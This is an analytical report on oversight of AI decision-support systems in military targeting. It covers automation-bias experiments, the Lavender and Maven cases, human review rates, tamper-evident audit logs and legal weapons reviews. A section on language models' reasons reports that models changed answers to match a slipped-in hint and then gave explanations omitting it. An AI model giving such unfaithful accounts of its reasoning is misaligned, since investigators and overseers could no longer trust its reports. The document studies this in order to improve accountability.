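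The experiment may overstate how alert people would be in a headquarters. Its advice was wrong about half the time, and no military would knowingly field software with that error rate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. An officer who has just seen ninety good nominations may be less ready for a bad one than a cadet who often receives bad advice.

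The experiments closest to real targeting are in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a detailed replica of an AI decision support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, particularly when the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky warns in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that this is a single study with clear limitations.

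This result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a computer. It is weaker evidence that they catch its errors, because a reviewer can reject more of the machine's targets without being any better at telling good ones from bad ones. More detail could also make people trust a recommendation that is wrong. A reader of Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they were under scrutiny, which is a fair question about any experiment of this kind.

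*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an Australian study by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, tested 81 trainee officers as gunners controlling a remote weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the participants relied on what they could see for themselves. A study of 81 people could miss a modest effect. Watching live video is also much more like the last moments of an attack than like approving a target folder, when a commander can't look inside a warehouse, for example, to check the software's output.

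*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulations in which participants identified people as enemies or civilian allies, then heard a robot's opinion and could change their answer. The robot's opinions were random, and they reduced participants' accuracy by about 20 percent. Participants were more likely to change their answer when it had been wrong, and they were less confident in those wrong answers. They were also less willing to reverse a "civilian ally" identification than an "enemy" one, so bad advice to attack was less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire.

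People may resist bad advice when they can check the answer and follow it when they are unsure, which would help reconcile these results. The West Point cadets had a guide and the Australians had video, while participants in the nine-country survey switched more in the harder rounds. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it directly.

Evidence on senior officers is scarce. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey measured what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions but did not test whether they catch its mistakes.

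### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that an Israeli system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000 of them. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the same report, the military had checked a sample and found that the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

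The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, the military's procedures include safeguards and promote critical use of such systems.

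Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute the military's use of Lavender to the confidence levels that human commanders accepted.

The public evidence can't settle the dispute, because the officers were anonymous and the military has not published its directives or records of how long reviews took. Both sides could be partly right, since the military may require an independent examination and some officers may still spend 20 seconds on it.

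By the reported figures, reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, that would be 3,700 people. Review time matters, but if wrongful strikes were mainly caused by a low threshold set by commanders, a stricter threshold would help more than longer reviews, because even a careful reviewer applying a loose standard will approve bad targets.

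### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 the monitoring group Airwars published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), one of the few attempts to look for an effect of AI targeting in records of civilian harm. Shabibi simply compared Airwars data on alleged US strikes in Somalia from the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when the military reportedly introduced Maven's image-recognition software there.

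Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that Airwars documented 64 alleged strikes before Project Maven's introduction and 153 afterwards. The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the rise in deaths. At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That explains 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily have arisen by chance, because there were so few strikes.

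The comparison cannot show that Maven caused any of this. Shortly before Maven was introduced, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The administration loosened a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let lower-level commanders approve strikes, and the military relied more on contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and deaths. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not compare those strikes with the rest. The analysis also does not include a similar region where the rules changed but Maven was not used.

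Shabibi found no evidence that AI reduced harm in Somalia, which is still relevant to the claim that AI makes strikes more precise. But this was an early, much narrower version of Maven. Bot Mutiny cites a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson, which reports that the first models correctly detected less than 30 percent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 percent. Those figures are not specific to Somalia and are weak evidence of the 2026 system's accuracy.

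Shabibi also describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, during which Maven reportedly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. A survivor said that he and two friends, who died, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software detected the vehicle correctly but people misjudged who was in it. An approval could have prevented that error only if someone had time to check who the occupants were.

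### A thousand nominations

An invented example shows how much the outcome depends on the quality of review. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. Reviewers mistakenly reject 5 percent of the correct targets and approve the other 855. The table shows the results when reviewers catch different shares of the wrong targets, with three other arrangements for comparison.

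| Review | Correct targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| One reviewer per target, who catches 30% of errors | 855 | 70 | 7.6% |
| One reviewer per target, who catches 90% of errors | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| One reviewer, who rejects half of all targets at random | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| Two independent reviewers, who each catch 30% and must both approve | 812 | 49 | 5.7% |

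A human has approved every target in the last four rows. In the 30 percent case, requiring approval only reduces the share of wrong targets from 10 percent to 7.6 percent, and forces would still attack 70 places or people by mistake.

The random reviewer catches 50 percent of the errors rather than 30 percent, but the approved list is as unreliable as the original. Algorithm aversion is therefore not a safeguard in itself. Rejecting more targets reduces the number of wrongful strikes, but the remaining targets are no more likely to be correct unless the reviewer can tell which nominations are bad.

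Catching more errors would mainly require more time. Reviewing each target once takes about 5.6 hours in total at 20 seconds each, and about 167 hours at ten minutes each, which would occupy 21 people for an eight-hour shift. No experiment shows that the extra time would raise the catch rate from 30 to 90 percent. The benefit would depend on how reviewers used the time, and ten minutes spent rereading the software's summary might achieve very little.

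### People make mistakes without AI too

Defenders of AI-DSS can fairly reply that unaided analysts also nominate wrong targets. The error rate of people using the software should be compared with that of people doing the same job without it. If analysts working alone were wrong 15 percent of the time, the software with even the weak review in the example would halve the error rate.

But the number of targets may also change. Suppose the analysts would have produced only 200 targets for attack, 30 of them wrong. With the software, 70 of 925 are wrong. Each strike is less likely to be a mistake, but there are more than twice as many mistaken strikes. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on whether the additional strikes were worth making. A campaign that ends sooner might harm fewer people overall, but the military would have to show that this had happened.

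Shereshevsky worries about the extra strikes AI makes possible, even when every target is lawful. The law of war permits attacks on military objectives but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or process every possible target. AI partly removes that limit. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have explored a rule that would presume an AI-assisted strike unlawful if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. This would limit the damage from some errors that reviewers miss, provided the estimate of civilian harm was sound.

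The hope that AI will free time for checking is realistic, at least in terms of staff numbers. At the XVIII Airborne Corps, 20 people could do targeting work that had once taken 2,000, so adding 21 reviewers would have used only about 1 percent of the staff saved. Giving one ten-minute review to each target in the Iran campaign, which averaged 340 a day, would take seven or eight people working eight-hour shifts, and a large headquarters could spare that many.

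Commanders may use the saved time for review, but they can also spend it finding and striking more targets. In Somalia the number of strikes rose after Maven arrived, though perhaps for other reasons. Without a written rule that reserves some of the saved time for review, commanders under pressure for speed will probably not use it that way.

Adding a machine does not always improve the result either. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment on spotting undersea threats, participants who were alert were no better at detecting or classifying threats with automatic cues than without them.

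### Which written requirements does the evidence favour?

The research best supports a rule that reviewers examine the original evidence and record a judgement before they see the software's recommendation. This would bring real reviews closer to the experiments in which cadets resisted most wrong advice. In the warehouse case, an officer would look at the images, the intercepted calls and the dated database entry, and decide what the building was, before learning that the software had ranked it ninth. The support is indirect, because none of these experiments compared people who judged first with people who saw the advice first. A first judgement is also not enough if people can abandon it without explanation, as participants did in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, so the rule should require a reason for any change.

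A blind second review, in which another person judges the target without knowing the first reviewer's conclusion, is worth doing for strikes that endanger civilians. In the example, using two weak reviewers brings a real but modest gain, and even that assumes their mistakes are unrelated. If both read the same outdated entry, as people may have done before the school strike in Minab, the second will probably repeat the first's error. The second reviewer should therefore have access to at least one source that the nomination did not use, if one exists.

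Workload limits also have some experimental support. In the undersea study, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. A rule that lets reviewers ask for relief when they feel unsure would miss those people, so a fixed limit on targets per shift is safer. At ten minutes per target, a reviewer could handle at most 48 in eight hours without a break, and a sensible limit would be lower. A commander might need to exceed the limit in an emergency, but should make that decision personally and record it.

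Training looks promising, but the evidence for it is less clear. The West Point cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did, even after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. But they could not show that training was the reason, because cadets differ from the public in many ways and the two surveys took place three years apart. The nine-country results also suggest that a short introduction to AI could leave people overconfident. Training should give reviewers practice at finding errors in realistic target folders, including folders from software that is usually right. It should also teach them when to accept advice, because the cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice.

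A minimum review time is the easiest of these requirements to write down and check, and it would stop 20-second approvals in deliberate targeting. It should be one part of a wider procedure, since an officer can leave a folder open for ten minutes without reading it. A fixed time also suits a target such as a warehouse better than an urgent one, such as a missile launcher about to fire.

Militaries could find out which combination works by planting known errors among the nominations in exercises and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the reviewers at a headquarters caught only 30 of 100 planted errors, their commander would know before a war that the approval step was not working.

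## What must be logged, and could a strike be reconstructed from the log?

The published American, British and NATO rules call for traceable AI, but none of them requires an AI-DSS to log each recommendation and what people did with it. Internal or classified orders may go further. With a good audit log, investigators could reconstruct what the software recommended, what each person had on screen and who approved the strike. The log would not show whether the data were true or how carefully anyone thought. It is still worth having, partly because nobody can enforce a minimum review time, or a rule that reviewers judge the evidence first, without a record of who did what and when.

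### What the published texts require

One way to tell whether a rule requires a log, rather than just expressing a wish for transparency, is to ask whether someone could break it by failing to record a particular event. The American principle of traceability fails this test. A command could satisfy the U.S. Department of Defense with thorough manuals and still have no record of what a colonel saw before approving the hypothetical warehouse as a target. The principle's wording is based on a 2019 proposal by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, which covered only what "technical experts" should understand. The department changed this to "relevant personnel", which could include a commander, but added no duty to record decisions.

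The department has put the principle into practice mainly for testing. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires test strategies to include model cards and data cards. A model card briefly describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails, and a data card explains where a dataset came from and how it was prepared. Test plans must also track changes to the data and the model by version. An investigator could learn from these documents what testers knew about the ranking software before it entered service, but not which version ranked the warehouse on a given morning. The manual leaves out generative AI until test methods for it mature, so it would not cover a language model that summarised the warehouse's folder.

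The NATO allies agreed on a principle of explainability and traceability, under which AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, but they did not list any event that a system must record.

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 contains firmer duties, mostly about how teams build and manage a system. It requires senior leaders to keep adequate evidence of their decisions on ethical risk. Teams must record the provenance of data from collection until the AI takes them in, and must keep all data that influence the output under version control. Read literally, these data rules would cover the warehouse's four-year-old database entry. But they appear under a heading about preparing data for machine learning, so the ministry may have meant only training and testing data.

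The public part of JSP 936 does not require a log of individual recommendations or of who viewed them. Part 2 might, but it is not public. The model cards and system cards in the industry guide that Burges Salmon describes also cover the system rather than its use on a particular day.

General records law fills part of the gap. The US Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions and essential transactions adequately, and officials may destroy records only under a schedule that the national archivist has approved. Staff should therefore already be keeping strike orders and lawyers' written advice. The Act does not mention confidence scores, and lawyers could argue over whether a display that someone looked at for four minutes is a record. Records can also be lost despite a legal duty to keep them. In 2013 the US Army admitted that it had lost many field records from Iraq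 and Afghanistan.

The EU AI Act, a civilian law, contains a much clearer duty. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database checked, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Other articles require the logs to be kept for at least six months. But the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An air headquarters that used face-matching software to find someone to attack would therefore have no duty under the Act to record who checked the match, unlike a police force that used similar software to find a suspect.

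Two bills in the US Senate would require logging, though each covers only half of the problem. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would apply to AI that supports lethal targeting, including software that merges intelligence or recommends targets. A senior official could not approve such software for operations until the department had logging and record retention good enough for oversight, investigation and after-action review. The bill would clearly cover the warehouse's ranking, but the department would decide what the log contained.

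Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* is more exact about what must be logged. It would require records of target selection data, decision logic and operator actions, "sufficiently detailed to enable post-engagement review of compliance". But it applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it would probably not cover an AI-DSS at a headquarters. Neither bill is law, but a rule with the scope of Gillibrand's and the record requirements of Schiff's would come close to what an investigator needs.

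### A model record for the warehouse

In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue that designers should build in auditability from the outset and that militaries need it at every stage of targeting, from target development to assessment after the strike. One practical reason to start early is that nobody can later recover what a screen showed if the software did not save it.

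The table gives an invented record for the warehouse. In this version, an analyst finds newer evidence and the strike takes place at night.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and dates | Satellite images, 7 May 2026; intercepted calls, 11 May 2026; database entry, last checked March 2022 | How old was the evidence, and where did it come from? |
| Model version | Ranking model 4.2, installed 2 May; set to favour ammunition supply | Which software and settings produced the result? |
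| Output and confidence | 14 May, 10:00: "probable ammunition store", 0.87; ninth of 60 | What did the software recommend, and how strongly? |
| Screen | Summary page with map and score; date of database entry visible only after a click | What could a reviewer see without searching? |
| Viewing | Analyst, 10:12–10:31, opened all three sources; colonel, 14:02–14:06, opened the summary, the drone video and the legal advice | Who looked at what, and for how long? |
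| Edits | 10:40: analyst adds drone video from 12 May and marks the database entry as out of date | What did people change or add? |
| Legal advice | 13:20: lawful with the smaller bomb and after dark, when the building next door is empty | What did the lawyer advise, and on what conditions? |
| Approver and reasons | Colonel, 14:06: "Crews unloaded rocket crates on Tuesday; depot entry disregarded as too old." | Who decided, and why? |
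| Strike | 22:40: one small bomb on the listed coordinates; crew saw nobody at the site at 22:35 | Did forces attack what the colonel approved, and under those conditions? |
| Assessment | 15 May: further explosions suggest stored ammunition; clinic windows broken; no known casualties | Was the judgement right, and whom did the strike harm? |

The log should hold a copy of each source as it stood at ten o'clock, not just a link. If someone corrected the database the following week, investigators who followed a link would see the corrected entry, and the analyst would look careless for having doubted the entry. The military also needs to keep a working copy of model 4.2. With the model, its settings and the original inputs, a technician could run the ranking again and see whether the warehouse still came ninth.

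The screen and viewing fields matter because a fact can be in a folder without anyone having seen it. In this record, the analyst opened the database entry and the colonel did not. That may be reasonable, since the analyst had already marked the entry as out of date. If the analyst had missed the date, these fields would show that nobody had checked it before the strike.

If the headquarters had kept only the final approval, the whole record would read "Colonel approved, 14 May, 14:06". If the building turned out to be a furniture store, investigators would know whom to question first but little else. The database might have been wrong, a software update might have moved the building up the list, the analyst might have skipped the images, or the crew might have hit the wrong building. All four errors would leave the same record, though each calls for a different remedy. Months later, the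 colonel may not remember one folder out of hundreds.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI reached its decision. Those planners can also explain afterwards how the warehouse got onto the list. If software takes over much of their work, fewer people can do this, so more of the explanation has to come from the record.

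The log should also include the nominations that reviewers rejected. In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations, a reviewer who caught 30 percent of the errors approved 925 targets and rejected 75. If the headquarters logged only approvals, it could not calculate the rejection rate, and it would lose the reviewer's reasons for those 75 rejections, which are probably the best clues to where the software goes wrong.

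### How a log can reveal tampering

After a bad strike, someone may be tempted to alter the record to make the strike look better. A common defence uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any piece of data into a short code. The same data always give the same code, but even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second record with the same code as the first.

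To protect a whole log, the system computes each entry's code from the new record and the previous entry's code together:

new code = hash(previous code, new record)

A version with small numbers shows the effect. The code starts at 0. For each new record, the log multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the record, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. In this example, the colonel looked at the folder for 20 seconds, and someone later changes the entry to 240.

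| Record | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score: 87 | 87 | 87 |
| Viewing time: 20 seconds, later changed to 240 | 723 | 943 |
| Approval time: 1406 | 888 | 729 |

The false viewing time changes its own code and the code for the approval, although nobody altered the approval. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 943 and 729 where the log has 723 and 888, and can see that the codes stop matching at the second entry. Anyone could defeat this simple formula with a little arithmetic, so real systems use far stronger functions such as SHA-256.

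A person who controls the entire log can still change the viewing time and recalculate every later code so that the log remains consistent, or delete the last few entries. Regularly sending the latest code to someone outside the unit, such as an inspector general, makes these changes detectable. If the inspector received 888 on the afternoon of the strike, a rewritten log that ends in 729 will not match. The inspector needs only the code, which reveals nothing about the target.

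The log must also show that the colonel gave the approval, not someone else at the colonel's desk. The House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc Package #1* (2026), a list of proposals for the annual defence bill, includes a pilot programme that would evaluate commercial technology for authenticating human authorisation of "consequential actions" and attributing it to a person. One obvious method is a personal digital key that signs each approval, although officers can share keys as they share passwords.

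Even a perfect chain proves only that nobody has altered the entries since the outside party received the code. If the database entry was false in 2022, it will still be false in the log. If an analyst telephoned a warning about displaced families and nobody typed it in, the chain will not show that anything is missing. A viewing time of four minutes shows that a folder was open, but the colonel may not have been reading it. The colonel's written reason is better evidence of thought, particularly if it mentions something the software's summary left out, but an officer could also write it by habit.

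### Lost connections and allied systems

An aircraft or a forward headquarters may lose contact with the main log, most likely during the fighting that investigators will later examine. The local system can keep its own chain and upload it when the connection returns. Its clock and the main log's clock may differ by several seconds, which could matter if a warning and a bomb release were close together, so each system should record when it last synchronised its clock. Staff should also mark the period without contact as a gap. They can add useful entries from memory afterwards, as long as they record the actual time of writing.

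The problem is harder with allies, because one country's commander may act on a recommendation from another country's model. The article on The Cove proposes that an Australian unit's after-action record name the model, its confidence, the checks people made and any flag about the training data. It also proposes flagging models that come from a partner or were recently updated. The flag would require fuller documentation but would not stop the strike.

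That gives the Australians a record of what they received, but not of how the ally produced it. An ally that refuses to share its intercepts or the details of its model could still send a hash of its full record on the day of the strike and keep the record secret. If the two governments later agreed to an inquiry, the ally could open the record and the Australians could check that it still matched the hash. Before using a shared system, the allies would have to agree to preserve such records and give each strike a common reference number.

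JSP 936 has a weaker provision for commercial suppliers, stating that contracts "should" consider access to data, algorithms and models. A government buying a targeting tool would be wise to make access to old model versions a firm contract term, since a company that replaces its model every month may have little reason to keep the version that ranked the warehouse.

### Storage, secrecy and retention

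A large headquarters could store these records. If each one took 200 megabytes, including still images, the 340 or so targets a day of the Iran campaign would have needed 68 gigabytes a day, or about 2.6 terabytes over 38 days, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Logging 5,000 nominations a day would take about a terabyte a day, which is still manageable. Hours of drone video would add much more, and a small unit in the field might have room only for the clips that people watched.

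Secrecy limits who can use the record of a strike. A record that combines intercepted calls with satellite images needs at least the classification of its most secret source, and a large collection of records could reveal how a force finds its targets. The UK Ministry of Defence makes a similar point about AI models, which may need a higher classification than any single item in their training data. One answer is to split the record, so that the sources stay in a restricted part while a wider group can read the times, the approver's role, the software version and whether AI nominated the target. That shorter version would have let Airwars compare AI-assisted strikes in Somalia with other strikes there.

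Access inside the military needs limits too. The engagement authority and the unit's staff need to read and add to the log, but nobody whose decisions it covers should be able to delete entries or administer the system. Lawyers, inspectors and investigators need to be able to read it without that unit's permission. The system should also record who reads the log, because an enemy agent would learn a great deal from it.

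The six-month retention period in the EU AI Act would be far too short for targeting. In 2026 Airwars was still examining strikes in Somalia from before 2020, and allegations of war crimes can reach a court decades later. The Cove would let each unit write its own retention rule. That is sensible for a trial but risky in the long term, because units rotate home and their computers get wiped. The defence ministry should set the period instead. It could keep the full record for many years wherever a strike took place or someone reported civilian harm, and delete bulky material on rejected nominations sooner, after analysts have used it to measure errors.

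### When a language model gives its reasons

A language model can write an explanation of its own recommendation, and many recent models produce a "chain of thought", a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the department to preserve these passages, which are easy to store and often useful. For instance, a passage might show that the model mistook the warehouse for a building with a similar name.

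A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. When researchers slipped a hint into a question, models often changed their answer to match the hint and then gave an explanation that left it out. A targeting model might write that the trucks at the loading bay were decisive when its ranking depended mostly on the old database entry. An investigator who trusted the explanation would then look into the trucks. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the department buy systems whose reasoning traces are faithful and whose makers declare any limits on interpreting those traces, but the department would still need some way to test whether a trace is faithful.

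The log should therefore label the model's reasons as one more output, like its confidence score. A saved copy of the model allows a better test, because a technician can remove the old database entry and run the ranking again. If the warehouse falls from ninth place to fortieth, the entry mattered a great deal, whatever reasons the model gave. Some language models give different answers to the same question, so the technician may need to run the ranking many times with and without the entry and compare the averages.

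### Does logging burden the people who use the system?

Officers could reasonably object that logging adds work for people who are already short of time. A commander with ninety seconds to decide should not spend thirty of them filling in a form. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who favours congressional oversight of these systems, also warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine against controls that constrain AI unnecessarily and lead to missed opportunities.

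But software can do most of the recording. In the model record, the system would automatically fill in the sources, model version, output, screen, viewing times and edits. Lawyers and damage analysts already write down their conclusions in many cases, so the log only has to store them. The main extra task is for the approver to write one sentence of reasons. At 20 seconds each, 340 sentences would take just under two hours a day across the headquarters. For urgent strikes, the system could record the commander's spoken reason, much as The Cove would replace its full verbal drill with a short checklist for the commander to sign.

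A more serious worry is that logging will change how people behave. Officers who know that a supervisor can see their viewing times may leave folders open to look diligent, or write cautious stock phrases instead of their real reasons. Some may avoid recording doubts that could later appear in a court case. A military could reduce this by keeping viewing times out of routine performance reports and using them mainly to study workloads and investigate strikes. It could not promise officers that the log would never count against them, because holding people responsible is one of the log's purposes. But the log would also protect a colonel who had asked the right questions about the warehouse and received a wrong answer.

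## Which reviews are required before use, after an update and after a strike?

Published rules require far more review of autonomous weapons than of AI decision-support systems. In the United States, an autonomous weapon normally needs a legal review and two rounds of approval by senior officials before forces use it, and a substantial change can start the process again. A decision-support system needs testing, but no published American rule clearly requires a legal review of it, or a new approval when its developers change the model. After a strike, the main reviews are the same whether or not software helped to choose the target. The US defence department has an instruction on assessing civilian harm, but it is unclear how far anyone still applies it.

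### Is an AI-DSS a "means or method of warfare"?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. When lawyers review a new bomb, for example, they ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether forces can aim it at a specific target. The bomb that hits the hypothetical warehouse clearly needs such a review, but lawyers disagree about whether the software that nominated the warehouse also needs one.

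The first argument against a weapons review is that an AI-DSS is not a means or method of warfare in the ordinary sense of those words. A means is usually something that forces use to cause harm, and a method is a way of using it, but a ranking harms nobody until a person acts on it. Militaries do not normally send maps, radios or intelligence databases for a weapons review, and an AI-DSS does much the same job. The second argument is that the legal test fits such software badly. No treaty bans a poor ranking, so the lawyer would nearly always reach the unhelpful conclusion that the software is lawful if people use it properly.

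On the other side, the drafters wrote "means or method" as well as "weapon", so the phrase should cover more than munitions. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews interprets it broadly, to include how forces intend to use a weapon. If a headquarters finds most of its targets with an AI-DSS, the software is arguably part of its method. It would also be odd to review target-recognition code inside a missile but not the same code on a headquarters server, where it could influence many more strikes. Some defects do affect compliance with the law. A tool that regularly missed half the civilians near a target would distort every proportionality judgement in the same direction, and a single review might catch this before hundreds of commanders relied on its figures.

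The second argument is persuasive for tools that nominate targets or estimate damage, but much less so for a program that translates intercepted calls. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want lawyers to review every AI-DSS as a means or method of warfare, which would cover both. A government could instead review only the targeting tools.

State practice does not settle whether Article 36 covers AI-DSS. The two countries whose use of AI-DSS has drawn the most attention, the United States and Israel, are not parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States conducts reviews under its own directives, which refer to weapons and weapon systems. Britain and Australia are parties and have review procedures, but only a minority of the other parties are known to have them. Governments almost never publish the results of their reviews, so outsiders can't tell how many have examined an AI-DSS. The Political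 Declaration of 2023 recommends steps "such as legal reviews" for military AI capabilities in general, including decision support, so a government can review its targeting software without taking a position on Article 36.

### The senior review for autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets the most demanding American review. Before a weapon it covers enters formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve it. Before fielding, the weapon needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

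In the first round, officials check that the weapon lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement, and that it will finish its attack within the time and area they intended, or else stop or request more input. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that realistic tests are planned, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. In the second round, they check that tests have shown both how the weapon performs against an enemy who fights back and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it goes wrong. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the data or the way forces use the weapon, and the legal review must be complete.

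Several kinds of weapon skip this process:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vessels and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects rather than people;
- supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous craft in a similar way;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

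A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles would therefore normally be exempt, but a drone that searches a district for ammunition stores and attacks any it finds would not. Any of the senior officials involved may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

For an exempt weapon, the department's acquisition rules are supposed to require a written finding that the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. An AI-DSS is outside the directive altogether, so nobody has to record why it needs no senior review. A short written finding of that kind would take little work, and whoever wrote it would have to consider whether software that sends coordinates straight to a drone is still only giving advice.

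### Testing and assurance before use

American testers usually distinguish developmental tests, which show whether a system does what its makers specified, from operational tests, which show whether ordinary users can do their job with it in realistic conditions. Operational tests matter more for an AI-DSS because its results depend on the people who read its output. A ranking model could do well on a set of labelled photographs and still mislead a tired analyst whose screen hides the date of a database entry.

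The department's 2024 testing manual does not yet cover generative AI, and NSPM-11 leaves the test methods for later. The department also has fewer people for testing, because in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff by about half.

A good test also needs many cases. If a tool makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 1 percent. After only 30 trials without a mistake, they could be equally confident only that the rate is below about 10 percent. At the pace of the Iran campaign, a 1 percent error rate would mean three or four wrong nominations a day if the software nominated every target.

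Britain's JSP 936 spreads assurance over the life of a system instead of relying on one senior decision. A team fielding the warehouse software would consult a lawyer and test the system's performance in its agreed context of use, and the yearly statements to the ministry would follow. JSP 936 doesn't require officials outside the project to withhold approval until the tests are finished, as the American officials can with an autonomous weapon.

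### Why an update can undo earlier tests

A test result applies to the software version, data and conditions used in the test. If any of these changes, the result may no longer hold.

The most obvious thing an update can change is the model. Suppose the old version misjudges 100 of 1,000 test buildings, and an update corrects 60 of those mistakes but makes 20 new ones. The new version makes 60 errors instead of 100, but analysts have learned where the old version fails and will not be looking for the 20 new mistakes. If most of those involve clinics, the new version could be more dangerous to civilians.

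A new data source can have a similar effect. If a developer connects a feed of lower-resolution commercial satellite images, a model that used to distinguish army trucks from civilian lorries may start to confuse them. A rule that requires a new test only for each new version of the model would not cover this case, because the model has not changed.

A change of theatre matters partly because the software may identify objects less accurately there. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven's accuracy was roughly 60 percent overall, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are too old to describe the current system, but they show that an overall average can be a poor guide to performance in conditions such as snow.

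The other reason is that real targets may be rarer in the new region. Suppose a tool flags 90 percent of ammunition stores and, by mistake, 5 percent of ordinary buildings. The table shows what happens when forces use the unchanged tool in another region.

| | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|
| Ammunition stores | 100 | 20 |
| Ordinary buildings | 900 | 1,980 |
| Stores flagged correctly | 90 | 18 |
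| Ordinary buildings flagged by mistake | 45 | 99 |
| Share of flagged buildings that are wrong | 33% | 85% |

The tool recognises buildings equally well in both regions, but most of its nominations in the second region are likely to be wrong. Someone who remembered only its results from the first region would trust it far too much there.

### Which texts require a fresh review?

Directive 3000.09 has the clearest triggers for a new review, but they apply only to weapons. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Smaller changes still require tests. After the initial operational testing, testers must check that a software change has not weakened critical safety features and identify any new ways the system can behave.

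| Text | What triggers another look? | Does it cover an AI-DSS? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | A substantial change means a new senior review; other changes mean tests | No |
| The department's 2024 testing manual | Test plans must track new versions of the data and model | Yes, but not generative AI |
| JSP 936 | A change in the agreed context of use | Yes |
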